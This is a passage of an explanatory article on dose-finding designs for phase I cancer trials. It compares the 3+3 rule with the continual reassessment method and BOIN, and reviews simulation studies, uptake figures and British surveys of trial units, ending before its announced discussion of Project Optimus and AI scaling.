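# Why cancer trials kept the 3+3 dose rule, how the FDA's Project Optimus changed dose selection, and what this suggests for rules on AI scaling

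## What is the 3+3 rule, and what are the alternatives?

A phase I cancer trial is the first trial of a new drug, or a new combination of drugs, in people. Its main purpose is to find a dose for phase II trials, which look for signs that the drug works. Phase I trials are small and usually have no comparison group, and most patients have advanced cancer that has progressed despite standard treatment. For decades most investigators have picked the dose with a counting rule called the 3+3. Statisticians have proposed many replacements. The two best known are the continual reassessment method (CRM), published in 1990, and the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), developed in the 2010s.

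### Why patients receive rising doses

Animal studies give only a rough guide to how much of a new drug a person can tolerate, so investigators start with a low dose and work upwards. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a protein called rViscumin in which the first patient received 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, 1% of the highest dose that dogs had tolerated. The trial led to a dose of 5,600 nanograms per kilogram. Starting near that dose would have been reckless given what was known at the time, but the patients on the lowest doses probably had little to gain. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the guiding principle as a compromise in which as few patients as possible receive doses too low to help, without giving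 up safety or slowing enrolment.

Patients enter the trial in small groups, called cohorts, and investigators may give a new cohort a higher dose only after seeing how the previous cohort fared. Traditionally, the percentage increase gets smaller as the dose rises. The second dose is double the first, the third is 67% higher than the second, the fourth is 50% higher than the third, and later increases are about a third each.

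A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect that counts against raising the dose because it meets a definition the investigators wrote before the trial. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) explain in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* that most definitions use a standard scale from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death) and include events of grade 3 or higher. Usually only events in the first cycle of treatment count. The details vary, and the rViscumin investigators left out nausea, vomiting and fever that they could control quickly. Deciding whether an event counts also takes a good deal of judgement, because these patients are very ill and the cancer may have caused it. Hather and Mackey (2008) note in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* that any event counts if investigators cannot rule out the drug as its cause.

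In American usage, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose at which the share of patients with a DLT stays acceptable, usually somewhere between 20% and 33%. In Europe and Japan, the MTD has traditionally meant the lowest dose that is too toxic, which Le Tourneau and colleagues call a misnomer. Under that convention, the dose one level below the MTD goes forward to phase II, so both conventions lead to the same recommended dose.

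### The 3+3, step by step

Investigators usually set a series of increasing dose levels in advance and treat three patients at the lowest. Their next step depends only on how many patients at the current dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

- None of three: the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- One of three: three more patients receive the same dose. If none of them has a DLT, so that the count stands at one in six, the dose goes up. If any of them does, the dose is too toxic.
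- Two or three of three: the dose is too toxic.

Once a dose proves too toxic, no later patient receives it, and the investigators return to the level below. If only three patients have received that lower dose, the investigators give it to three more. If at most one of the six has a DLT, that level is the MTD and the trial ends. If two or more do, the investigators step down again. If the lowest dose is too toxic, they either close the trial or try a fraction of the starting dose.

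*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a trial in advanced gastric cancer that followed the 3+3 rule almost exactly. Patients received a fixed dose of one drug, docetaxel, with rising doses of a second, 5-fluorouracil. The first level (250 mg per square metre of body surface a day) caused no DLT. At 500 mg one patient had a DLT, so three more took the same dose, without one. At 750 mg two patients had DLTs, so the investigators stopped there and recommended 500 mg.

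Published versions of the rule differ in small ways. Some authors take the level below the toxic one as the MTD without requiring six patients there. In one early version, the investigators add three more patients after *any* toxicity in the first three, even if two or all three of them had one. This doesn't change the chance of escalating, since every version requires either no DLTs in three patients or one in six.

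### Where the rule came from

The 3+3 descends from the "up-and-down" methods that Dixon and Mood introduced in the late 1940s. In the simplest version, one subject receives a dose, and the next receives a higher dose if the first had no reaction and a lower one if they did. Testing settles around the dose at which half of the subjects react. That dose is far too toxic for a cancer trial, and the simple version never caught on there. The 3+3 keeps the trial at less toxic doses by treating patients in threes and raising the dose only when none or almost none of them have serious side effects.

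The rule does not seem to have come from a statistical argument. Later papers often link it to the statistician Barry Storer, but Storer (1989) criticised it in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, where he already labelled it "traditional" and called its development "largely ad hoc". Trial protocols rarely gave a strict numerical definition of the MTD, so Storer took it to be the dose at which a third of patients would have a DLT, which seemed closest to what clinicians intended. He pointed out that nothing in the traditional design makes it stop near that dose, or near any other particular rate of toxicity.

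The 3+3 both assigns doses and determines the MTD. Storer proposed separating these jobs. A very simple rule would decide which patients get which dose, and a statistical analysis at the end would estimate the MTD from all of the results. A year later, the CRM used a statistical model during the trial to choose doses.

### What three or six patients can reveal

Suppose that the true probability of a DLT at some dose is p. The investigators go past this dose in one of two ways. Either all three of the first patients are free of DLTs, which has probability (1−p)³, or exactly one of the first three has a DLT and none of the next three does, which has probability 3p(1−p)² × (1−p)³. Together:

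P(escalate) = (1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)⁵

This comes to about 91% when p is 0.1, 71% at 0.2, 49% at 0.3 and 17% at 0.5. So the rule separates mild doses from dangerous ones, but not sharply. Investigators would go higher about half the time from a dose where 30% of patients would have a DLT, and about one time in six from a dose where half of them would.

The 9% chance of halting at a dose with a true rate of 10% compounds over a long ladder. If five successive levels each have a true rate of 10%, a trial has only about a 61% chance of getting past all five. Long ladders are common. Le Tourneau and colleagues looked at the first human trials of 25 drugs that later won US approval and found that 21 used the 3+3, and more than half of those 21 had six or more dose levels.

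The final DLT count gives a very imprecise estimate of how toxic the selected dose is. One DLT in six patients is an observed rate of 17%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%, so the dose could cause DLTs in almost no patients or in more than half of them.

Strictly speaking, the 3+3 has no target toxicity rate. Hather and Mackey explain that the MTD under this design is simply the dose the procedure yields, not an estimate of some separate quantity. The toxicity rate at that dose depends on how steeply toxicity rises with dose, and earlier studies they cite put it between 19% and 29% on average. They also worked out a worst case, in which every dose below some point is harmless and every dose from that point up has a true rate of 25%. In that case, the trial has a 57% chance of selecting one of the 25% doses. That chance is worryingly high for a team that considers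 25% too toxic, though it will be lower for most real drugs.

The 3+3 is the most familiar *rule-based* design, meaning that fixed rules set the next dose based on how many patients have dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), without a statistical model. Others include "best of five", in which investigators still raise the dose if two of five patients have DLTs.

### The continual reassessment method

In a *model-based* design, investigators fit a curve of toxicity against dose to the results from all patients so far, and use it to choose the next dose. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the best known of these designs in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). Their motive was partly ethical, because they wanted each patient to receive the dose that all the current evidence indicates is closest to the right one. They also argued that the full shape of the toxicity curve is of little interest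 in these trials, so a very simple model is enough if it is roughly correct near the right dose.

The trial team begins by setting a target rate, say 30%. Clinicians then guess the probability of a DLT at each dose level. These guesses, which have to rise with the dose, are known as the skeleton. The common one-parameter version of the model adjusts all of them at once:

probability of a DLT at dose i = (guess for dose i)^exp(a)

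When a is 0, the exponent is 1 and the guessed probabilities don't change. A positive a makes the exponent greater than 1, which lowers them all, because a number between 0 and 1 shrinks when raised to a higher power. A negative a raises them all. An exponent of 1.5 turns a guess of 30% into 16%, and an exponent of 0.5 turns it into 55%. The curve in the 1990 paper, given in Brock's *Continual Reassessment Method*, has the same form in different notation.

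The updating step usually uses Bayes' theorem. Before the trial, the parameter a has a probability distribution centred on zero, which is wider the less the team trusts its initial guesses. After each cohort, the distribution shifts towards values of a that fit the results better. The team then recalculates the estimated toxicity at every dose and gives the next cohort the dose whose estimate is closest to the target. A more cautious variant picks the closest dose whose estimate does not exceed the target. The method takes its name from this repeated reassessment.

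Brock works through a small example. The initial guesses of DLT risk at five doses are 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%, and the target is 25%. Two patients take the third dose and one takes the fourth, all without a DLT. Two take the fifth, and one of them has a DLT. The updated estimates are about 1%, 3%, 10%, 22% and 37%, so the next patient gets the fourth dose, which is closest to the target. The estimates for the first two doses changed even though nobody took them, because all five estimates depend on a, which every result updates.

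This sharing of information makes the CRM efficient, but it can also lead to alarming jumps in dose. Lévy, Zohar and colleagues (2006), in *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, used a closely related one-parameter curve to test a leukaemia drug at five doses. They guessed that the DLT rates would be 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%, and their target was 33%. Three patients took the lowest dose without a DLT. The estimate for the top dose then fell from 50% to 11%, which was still the closest to 33%, so by the calculation the next three patients should have received twelve times the dose just tested. The investigators declined on ethical grounds and used the third dose, where one of three patients had a DLT. The remaining four cohorts all took the fourth dose, where four of twelve patients had a DLT. This dose became the MTD, with an estimated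 rate of 36%, but even with twelve patients the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 16% to 59%.

Most model-based designs now include safeguards against jumps of this kind, commonly a ban on skipping untested doses, and the doctors always make the final decision.

A model also works well when data are revised during a trial. The rViscumin investigators, who used a CRM, decided long afterwards that their first DLT should not have counted, because it had resolved the same day. They re-estimated the curve without it and continued the trial. Burnett and colleagues report that the trial would otherwise have ended on a lower dose. Under a 3+3, the original count would already have determined which doses later patients received.

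### BOIN

The CRM requires fitting a model after every cohort, and many clinicians see it as a black box. In *model-assisted* designs, the statistician uses a model only once, before the trial, to produce a table of decisions. The investigators then only have to count the patients with dose-limiting toxicities and look up the decision. BOIN is the most widely used of these designs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as fit for purpose in 2021.

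Its origin is *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2013), which treats each choice of dose as a decision that can go wrong and sets the boundaries to make wrong decisions as rare as possible. The team chooses a target rate φ and two further rates: φ₁, low enough that the dose should clearly go up, and φ₂, high enough that it should clearly come down. The defaults are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. For a target of 30% they are 18% and 42%. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the resulting boundaries:

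escalate at or below λₑ = log[(1−φ₁)/(1−φ)] / log[φ(1−φ₁)/(φ₁(1−φ))]

de-escalate above λ_d = log[(1−φ)/(1−φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1−φ)/(φ(1−φ₂))]

For the 30% target, the boundaries are about 0.236 and 0.358. An observed toxicity rate at the lower boundary fits true rates of 18% and 30% equally well. Anything below it fits 18% better, which is a reason to raise the dose. The upper boundary is the equivalent point between 30% and 42%, and anything above it is a reason to lower the dose. Neither boundary depends on how many patients have taken the dose, so both stay the same throughout the trial.

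After each cohort, the investigators divide the number of DLTs at the current dose by the number of patients treated at that dose. They raise the dose if the result is at or below 0.236, lower it if the result is above 0.358, and otherwise treat the next cohort at the same dose. A safety rule removes a dose, and all higher ones, once there is more than a 95% probability that its true DLT rate exceeds the target. The trial runs until it reaches a sample size fixed in advance. Where the observed rate falls from one dose to the next higher one, the statistician then averages the rates of neighbouring doses until the rates no longer fall as the dose rises. The MTD is the dose whose adjusted rate is closest to 30%.

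### Two toxicities in six patients

The 3+3 and BOIN with a 30% target lead to the same next step for most small counts. The BOIN column below follows the decision table in *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025).

| DLTs at the current dose | 3+3 | BOIN, 30% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Go up | Go up |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more | Treat three more |
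| 2 of 3 | Go down for good | Go down |
| 1 of 6 | Go up, or declare the MTD if the next dose has failed | Go up, unless the safety rule has removed the next dose |
| 2 of 6 | Go down for good | Treat three more |
| 3 of 6 | Go down for good | Go down |
| 3 of 9 | Never arises | Treat three more |

BOIN and the 3+3 differ in the row for two in six. The observed rate of 33% lies between BOIN's two boundaries, so investigators using BOIN give three more patients the same dose. Under the 3+3, investigators permanently abandon that dose.

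The CRM has no row in the table because its recommendation also depends on results at the other doses. For example, a trial might have a target DLT rate of 30% and initial guesses of 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60% for its five doses. Three patients at the first dose and three at the second had no DLT, and two of six at the third did. For simplicity, this example uses the value of a that best fits these results, a likelihood method that Wheeler and colleagues describe as an alternative to Bayesian updating. The estimated DLT rates are then about 24% for the third dose and 38% for the fourth. The third is closer to the target, so the next patients stay there, as under BOIN. If three more patients had taken the second dose without a DLT, the estimates would drop to about 20% and 35%, and the calculation would favour the fourth dose, even though the results at the third dose were unchanged. Many clinicians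 would object to raising the dose after two DLTs in six patients, and some trials bar any increase directly after a patient has had a DLT.

These responses can be reasonable, since two DLTs in six patients are compatible with true rates from about 4% to 78%. But the 3+3 rules out a dose permanently on the evidence of six people, without requiring anyone to say what rate of toxicity would justify that. Hather and Mackey took an earlier Bayesian interval design, a relative of BOIN, and found settings under which it assigns patients exactly as the 3+3 does. The target rate in those settings was 17%. Giving up on a dose after two DLTs in six patients makes much more sense for a team that wants 17% than for one that would accept 30%. The CRM and BOIN require the team to choose a target rate, and in most simulation studies they also find the corresponding dose more often than the 3+3 does.

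### What all three designs assume

Investigators who use any of the three designs to find the MTD assume that toxicity rises with the dose. The 3+3 relies on this assumption to justify lowering the dose after a bad result, the CRM builds it into its curve, and BOIN uses it for the smoothing at the end. The assumption is reasonable for most drugs.

The search for the MTD also assumes that the highest tolerable dose is the one worth finding. All three calculations use only toxicity, with no information about whether tumours shrink. Le Tourneau and colleagues explain that this is because the methods date from the era of cytotoxic drugs, the classic chemotherapies that kill dividing cells, and doctors assumed that both the benefit and the harm from these drugs grow with the dose. If that is right, the MTD is also the most effective dose that patients can tolerate.

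The assumption that a higher dose works better may well be wrong for newer drugs. A drug that blocks one particular molecule may give no more benefit once that molecule is fully blocked, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that the benefit of many immune therapies levels off while toxicity keeps rising. In 2009, Le Tourneau and colleagues compiled a table of approved drugs and their first trials. Toxicity ended escalation in the trials of all 14 cytotoxic drugs, but five of the trials of the 11 targeted drugs stopped for another reason. Four stopped because of the drug's concentrations in the body, and the fifth because of evidence that the drug was already blocking its target. The basic forms of the CRM and BOIN look for the same dose as the 3+3, but find it more accurately. Later versions of both also take benefit into account.

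## How long did the rule outlast the evidence against it?

Statisticians had a worked-out alternative to the 3+3, the CRM, by 1990. Three decades later, about three-quarters of newly published phase I cancer trials still used the 3+3. The evidence against the rule built up gradually, mostly from computer simulations. It strongly supports one criticism, that the 3+3 often picks a dose below the one investigators say they want when a trial has many dose levels. It is much less clear whether patients were worse off as a result.

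### Thirty years of slow uptake

In 1996, a joint meeting of the US National Cancer Institute and the European Organization for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) concluded that phase I trials should give more precise dose recommendations. But according to *Accelerated Titration Designs*, a review from about the same time found that few investigators were using the designs statisticians had developed for that purpose over the previous decade.

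Later reviews found that few cancer trials used model-based designs. Rogatko and colleagues (2007), in *Translation of innovative designs into phase I trials*, covered 1,235 trials published from 1991 to 2006, and Chiuzan and colleagues (2017) covered 1,712 published from 2008 to 2014. According to Wheeler and colleagues, 20 trials in the first review (1.6%) and 92 in the second (5.4%) used a model-based design. Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, put the share at 6.4% for 2012 to 2014. For 2014 to 2019, Li and colleagues quote 7% for model-based designs and 1% for model-assisted ones, but cite no source.

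Li and colleagues then did their own count for 2020 to 2022. They searched PubMed for "phase I" and "clinical trials", excluded articles outside oncology, and read the 210 they could get in full. If an article described several parallel groups of patients, they counted each group as a trial. Of the 218 trials that raised doses, 161 (74%) used the 3+3, 14 used some form of CRM, and 10 used a model-assisted design, usually BOIN. Companies used the 3+3 about as often as academic sponsors did (73% against 75%).

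| Trials published | Work by statisticians | Designs in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2006 | CRM published in 1990; a few methods papers a year in the 1990s | 1.6% model-based |
| 2008–2014 | Methods papers pass 20 a year in the 2010s | 5.4% model-based |
| 2014–2019 | BOIN published in a statistics journal in 2015; more than 40 methods papers a year from 2017 | About 7% model-based, 1% model-assisted |
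| 2020–2022 | More than 40 methods papers a year | 6% model-based, 5% model-assisted, 74% 3+3 |

The counts of methods papers come from *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026), which found 722 published between 1990 and September 2025. These counts are only a loose measure of the evidence against the 3+3, because about 68% of the papers proposed a new design or an extension of one, and only about 7% were mainly intended to compare existing designs.

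The usage figures are rough too. Chiuzan and colleagues found about 245 trials for each year they covered, while Li and colleagues found about 70 articles a year, so the second count probably misses most of what was published. Li and colleagues' sample is also small, with 24 model-based and model-assisted trials out of 218, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 7% to 16%. They report that use of the 3+3 fell from 88% to 74%, but the 88% comes from a review that covered only trials of drug combinations. The 74% counts 17 trials that didn't report a method, and among those that did, the 3+3's share was 80%. If the figures for 2014 to 2019 are right, the model-based share has hardly changed since then, and most of the recent growth is in model-assisted designs.

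A smaller count by Phillips and Mondal (2022), in *Improving early phase oncology clinical trial design*, also supports this. It covered 52 publications on single drugs from 2007 to 2022. Rule-based designs accounted for about 77% overall and 71% in the most recent years.

The 3+3 is not the only rule-based design. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, examined 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs and found the standard 3+3 in only 49%, accelerated titration in 42% and a CRM in 7%. In accelerated titration, investigators treat one patient per dose until side effects appear, then switch to the 3+3. So even investigators who wanted to move faster usually kept the old rule once side effects appeared.

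Published trials also reflect choices that investigators made years earlier, because planning, enrolment, follow-up and publication all take time. Many of the trials published in 2020 must have been designed when BOIN was still new. Protocols give a more current picture, because investigators write them before the trial begins. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* (2023) covers 58 oncology protocols, of which 72% were rule-based, 12% model-assisted and 7% model-based. The newer designs had a somewhat higher share than in the published trials, but the 3+3 and its relatives were still much more common.

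### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true toxicity rate at each dose in a real trial, but a statistician can set those rates in a simulation and have a computer generate patients who have dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at those rates. After running each design thousands of times, the statistician can count how often it picked the right dose. These results are called the design's *operating characteristics*.

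Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008) ran a fairly typical comparison in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3*, intended to guide their own institution's policy. They simulated 1,000 trials for each of eight scenarios, with five or eight dose levels and a target DLT rate of 25%. One version of the CRM treated 20 patients one at a time. Another treated patients in threes from the lowest dose upwards, as the 3+3 does, and needed about as many patients in most scenarios. The table shows how often each design picked the correct dose.

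| Position of the correct dose | CRM, one at a time | CRM, in threes | 3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th of 5 (three scenarios) | 57–67% | 61–69% | 26–39% |
| 8th of 8 (two scenarios) | 55–61% | 56–65% | 23–32% |
| 7th of 8 | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| 4th of 8 | 43% | 47% | 26% |
| 2nd of 8 | 48% | 48% | 41% |

Averaged over the eight scenarios, the one-at-a-time CRM was right 52% of the time and the 3+3 was right 30% of the time.

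Most of the gap arises because the 3+3 tends to stop too early. In one of the five-dose scenarios, the true rates were 6%, 9%, 13%, 16% and 25%, so the top dose was the right one. A 3+3 trial has about a 60% chance of getting past the first four doses, and then about a 60% chance of accepting the fifth, with no DLTs in three patients or one in six. The combined chance is 36%, close to the 33% in the simulation. The CRM does better because an isolated DLT at a low dose counts for less once other patients have tolerated higher doses. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call the 3+3 "memoryless" because it ignores what happened at the other doses.

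The CRM also gave more patients the correct dose, but this depended heavily on treating them one at a time. On average, about 40% of patients received the correct dose under the one-at-a-time CRM, compared with 20% under the CRM in groups of three and 17% under the 3+3. Chance made results vary widely between trials. In the first scenario, the one-at-a-time CRM gave an average of 44% of patients the correct dose, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between trials. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) examines how such designs behave with so few patients.

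### Do the scenarios favour the CRM?

Defenders of the 3+3 object that a simulation's results depend on the scenarios chosen for it. The objection has some force here, because the correct dose was the highest one available in five of the eight scenarios. A design that escalates readily does well in such scenarios because it cannot overshoot the correct dose. In those five, the one-at-a-time CRM was right 61% of the time and the 3+3 was right 31% of the time. In the other three, the CRM's lead was much smaller, at 37% to 29%.

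The number of dose levels also matters. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with only three levels and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 found the right dose 46% of the time on average, while the CRM's average ranged from 36% to 49%, depending on cohort size and the initial guesses about toxicity. With one set of guesses, the CRM's success rate ranged from 28% to 92% across scenarios, compared with 30% to 63% for the 3+3. Hinsley concluded that the CRM brought no benefit in this setting. This is a serious point in the rule's favour, since half of the dose-raising trials Li and colleagues counted had only two or three dose levels.

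*Comparative review of novel model-assisted designs for phase I* (Zhou, Murray and colleagues, 2018) avoided hand-picked scenarios by generating 10,000 at random. It found that the CRM, BOIN and a similar design called Keyboard performed about equally well. But it compared the newer designs with each other, so it gives little evidence of how far the 3+3 falls behind.

Statistical models also don't guarantee accuracy. Zhou, Yuan and Nie (2018), in *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel phase I trial designs*, found that two model-based designs with strong built-in overdose protection were so cautious that they were relatively poor at finding the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). They rated BOIN as competitive with the CRM and simpler to run. Yuan is one of BOIN's developers, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

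### Twenty-two real trials, reanalysed

Some clinical investigators say that simulations are not convincing enough to justify a more complicated design. Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, responded by applying the CRM and BOIN to the results of real trials. They drew 60 trials at random from the 1,591 rule-based ones that Chiuzan and colleagues had found, and kept the 22 that followed the 3+3, identified an MTD, published their toxicity data and had at least three dose levels. The trials they dropped included ten in which the investigators had departed from the 3+3 or added a dose partway through, which suggests that the rule is not always as easy to follow as it looks.

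The first analysis used the published results unchanged to determine which dose each method would have selected as the MTD. With a target rate of 25%, the CRM selected the published MTD in 12 trials, a dose one level higher in nine and a dose one level lower in one. BOIN selected the published MTD in 14 trials and a dose one level higher in eight.

Both methods chose a higher dose than the original investigators did in the same eight trials. In five of them, the higher dose had caused DLTs in two of six patients, the result that makes a 3+3 trial abandon a dose for good. In a sixth, it had caused DLTs in three of 12. In the other two, the original investigators had not used the 3+3 to select the MTD, so the difference cannot be attributed to the rule. The fairest count of trials in which the 3+3 led to a lower dose than both other methods is therefore six of 22, or 27%, rather than the "about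 40%" in the paper's summary.

The target DLT rate matters at least as much as the choice of design. When Silva and colleagues raised the target from 25% to 30%, the number of trials in which the CRM recommended a dose above the published MTD rose from nine to 16. Some of those recommendations look reckless. In a trial of a drug called AZD4877, none of the seven patients at the fourth dose had a DLT during escalation, and both patients at the fifth dose did. With a 30% target, the CRM recommended the fifth dose because the clean results at the lower doses reduced its toxicity estimates for every dose, while BOIN recommended the fourth. Silva and colleagues recommend a 25% target for the CRM because a 30% target leads to more recommendations of doses that are too toxic.

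In the second analysis, the researchers reran each trial 1,000 times from the beginning and let the newer designs choose each patient's dose. They used real patients' results where they could and simulated the rest from the observed toxicity rates. The newer designs usually ended one level higher in eight trials and at the same level in 14. But about half of the patient data in the CRM runs and about a quarter in the BOIN runs was simulated.

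Silva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true MTD in any of these trials. The higher doses had observed toxicity rates closer to 25%, but they may not have been better for patients. The results also depend on which trials were sampled. Fifteen of the 60 trials never identified an MTD and five recorded no DLTs, and in trials like these the choice of design may make little difference to the final dose.

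Not every reanalysis finds a difference in the MTD. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, applied the 3+3 and six versions of the CRM with different initial guesses to data from one trial of the drug AZD3514. All seven methods gave the same MTD, though they differed in how many patients received doses that were too low or too high.

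### The requiem

By 2015, some of the rule's critics wanted to retire it. That year, Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau called their article, *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, a requiem for the 3+3. A year later Nie, Rubin and colleagues, a group that included FDA staff, published *Rendering the 3 + 3 Design to Rest*.

Paoletti and colleagues argue that the 3+3 is less accurate, but they put more weight on its inflexibility. Phase I trials had grown from small toxicity studies into larger ones with several aims, and the rule could not use most of the data they produced. When a drug is combined with radiotherapy, for instance, serious harm may appear months after treatment starts. Under a 3+3, investigators have to stop enrolling while they wait to see whether the last three patients are safe. The time-to-event CRM, a version of the CRM, lets them continue by giving partial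 weight to patients whose follow-up is incomplete. In one example with 25 patients and four dose levels, it shortened the trial from 36 months to 13 but slightly raised the risk of overdosing.

Of the patients who took the lung cancer drug ceritinib at the MTD, 62% needed a lower dose after the third cycle of treatment. The standard 3+3 and the standard CRM can miss such problems because they use only data from the first cycle, but statisticians have extended the CRM to estimate the risk in each cycle.

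They also make a weaker argument, noting that a quarter of the cancer drugs registered by the FDA carry a labelled dose different from the one identified in phase I. This is a fair criticism of phase I trials in general, but it doesn't show that the CRM would have done better, since the basic CRM is also designed to find the MTD.

In their requiem for the 3+3, Paoletti and colleagues accept that it has worked reasonably well for chemotherapy drugs whose effective and dangerous doses are close together. They note that the CRM can overreact to an early DLT, which sometimes turns out to be a symptom of the cancer, and that the 3+3 handles this better. They also point out that in simulations every design usually finds the correct dose less than 60% of the time. They think the main limits are the small number of patients and the crude measure of harm. In 54 EORTC trials, investigators recorded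 25,000 adverse events that might have been due to the treatment, but only the 161 that counted as DLTs helped determine the MTD. A basic CRM would not have used the other events either.

After the requiem, the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Back to The Past* reported that some academics still wanted to keep the 3+3 and improve it, even as the FDA was pushing companies away from it.

### Is the rule at least safe?

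Defenders of the 3+3 often say that it errs on the side of caution. Simulations by Iasonos and colleagues partly support this. The typical 3+3 trial had two or three patients with DLTs, while the typical one-at-a-time CRM trial had three to six. The difference was largest when the second of eight doses was correct, with three patients having DLTs under the 3+3 and six under the CRM, although the CRM also treated more patients in that case (20, compared with about 12).

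Data from real trials suggest the opposite. Paoletti and colleagues cite a comparison of first-in-human trials of targeted drugs in which an average of nine patients received doses above the MTD in trials that used the 3+3 or accelerated titration, compared with four in trials that used the CRM. The CRM trials covered a much wider range of doses. But the comparison draws on the same 84 trials that Le Tourneau and colleagues reviewed in 2012, and only about six of them used a CRM. Paoletti and colleagues also warn that investigators may have picked the CRM for drugs they expected to be mild.

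*Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014), a larger review of completed model-guided trials, found no sign that they were reckless. An average of 18% of patients had a DLT, and 74% received the MTD or a dose one level away from it. The review has no matching set of 3+3 trials, so it can't show which design is safer.

The claim of caution holds up better for the dose that a trial recommends. When the 3+3 picks the wrong dose, it is usually too low. A low dose is safer for later patients but may be less effective, though for some drugs the loss may be small or zero. Brock and colleagues found in *Is more better?* (2021) that the chance of a tumour responding often did not rise with the dose. In those cases, a 3+3 trial that stopped raising the dose early would, by luck, have benefited patients.

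### Can later patients correct the dose?

Investigators rarely rely on six patients alone. Many trials add an expansion cohort, a further group of patients given the selected dose to provide more data on it. Defenders of the 3+3 can reasonably say that an imprecise MTD matters less if more data will follow.

The trials that Silva and colleagues reanalysed suggest that expansion cohorts are better at revealing that a dose is too high than that it is too low. Eight of the 22 trials had an expansion cohort, and in every one the extra patients took the dose that the investigators had already selected. Such a cohort can reveal that the selected dose is too toxic, but it doesn't test the next dose up. Across the eight trials, only four of the 79 extra patients (5%) had a DLT, far below the usual targets of 20% to 33%. In a trial of the drug E7820, for example, the investigators chose the fifth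 dose after two of six patients had DLTs at the sixth. One of 13 further patients then had a DLT at the fifth dose. The CRM and BOIN would both have chosen the sixth.

A low rate in the expansion cohort does not prove that the next dose level would have been better. In three of the eight trials, both patients who received that level had DLTs, so the ideal dose may have been between the two levels.

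The 3+3's defenders are right that investigators can correct the dose using results from later patients, but the rule includes no guidance on how to respond to toxicity in an expansion cohort. Paoletti and colleagues give the example of two severe toxicities among eight additional patients. The 3+3 has no threshold for that result, so investigators have to use their own judgement about whether to lower the dose. With a CRM, they can add the new patients to the model and recalculate.

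### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared how patients fared under the two kinds of design, in the trials themselves or in later treatment. A proper test would randomly assign new drugs to a 3+3 or a model-based first trial and follow each drug to approval or failure. Most cancer drugs fail for reasons unrelated to the dose, so the test would need a very large number of drugs to detect a difference. Looking back at past trials is hard for the same reason. Silva and colleagues could not connect most of their 22 trials to later trials or approved doses, because many of the drugs went no further.

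The nearest substitute is another simulation, in which Conaway and Petroni (2019) modelled drug development from phase I through phase III, the large trials that usually decide approval. According to Silva and colleagues, of the simulated drugs that succeeded in phase III, a substantially higher proportion were effective when the first trial had used the CRM or BOIN. No one has yet shown this result with real drugs.

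## Why did clinicians and trial units keep it?

Riviere and colleagues suggest that the lack of evidence from real trials may have made clinical teams and companies slower to trust the newer designs. But when researchers in Britain asked trial teams, the teams named mostly practical obstacles. They lacked training, they had little time or money for design work before a grant arrived, and the doctors in charge preferred the 3+3. Most of the data come from two surveys. Love and colleagues searched the literature in 2015 and found that much of the rest is opinion.

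### Two British surveys

Jaki's *Uptake of adaptive and Bayesian methods* describes a survey, published in 2013, of Britain's clinical trials units. These groups, mostly in universities and hospitals, run a large part of the country's publicly funded trials. Of the 39 units, 35 replied, but only eight ran phase I trials. Seven of those eight used the 3+3, and the units had one CRM trial in planning between them. Of the 23 units that ran early trials of any kind, seven did not know the CRM, about twenty years after its publication.

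Jaki then visited 13 units and asked how they chose a design. Sometimes one member of staff designed the study alone or with outside experts, sometimes the whole unit discussed it, and sometimes the investigator (the doctor leading the trial) insisted on a particular design. Jaki concluded that investigators drive the choice. That may well be right, but it is largely statisticians' account of doctors, since most of the people who answered Jaki's survey were statisticians, according to *Missing steps in a staircase* (Dimairo, Boote and colleagues, 2015).

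Love and colleagues heard from both professions. They approached 200 people in three groups and got 79 replies.

| Group | Approached | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors working with the drug company AstraZeneca | 62 | 14 (23%) |
| Chief investigators of trials reviewed by a committee of the charity Cancer Research UK | 45 | 22 (49%) |
| People registered for a conference workshop on dose-finding | 93 | 43 (46%) |

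The 79 people included 31 chief investigators and 30 statisticians. The others were trial managers, a funder and people in other roles. About a third were new to dose-finding studies, and about half had worked on a trial whose design was not rule-based.

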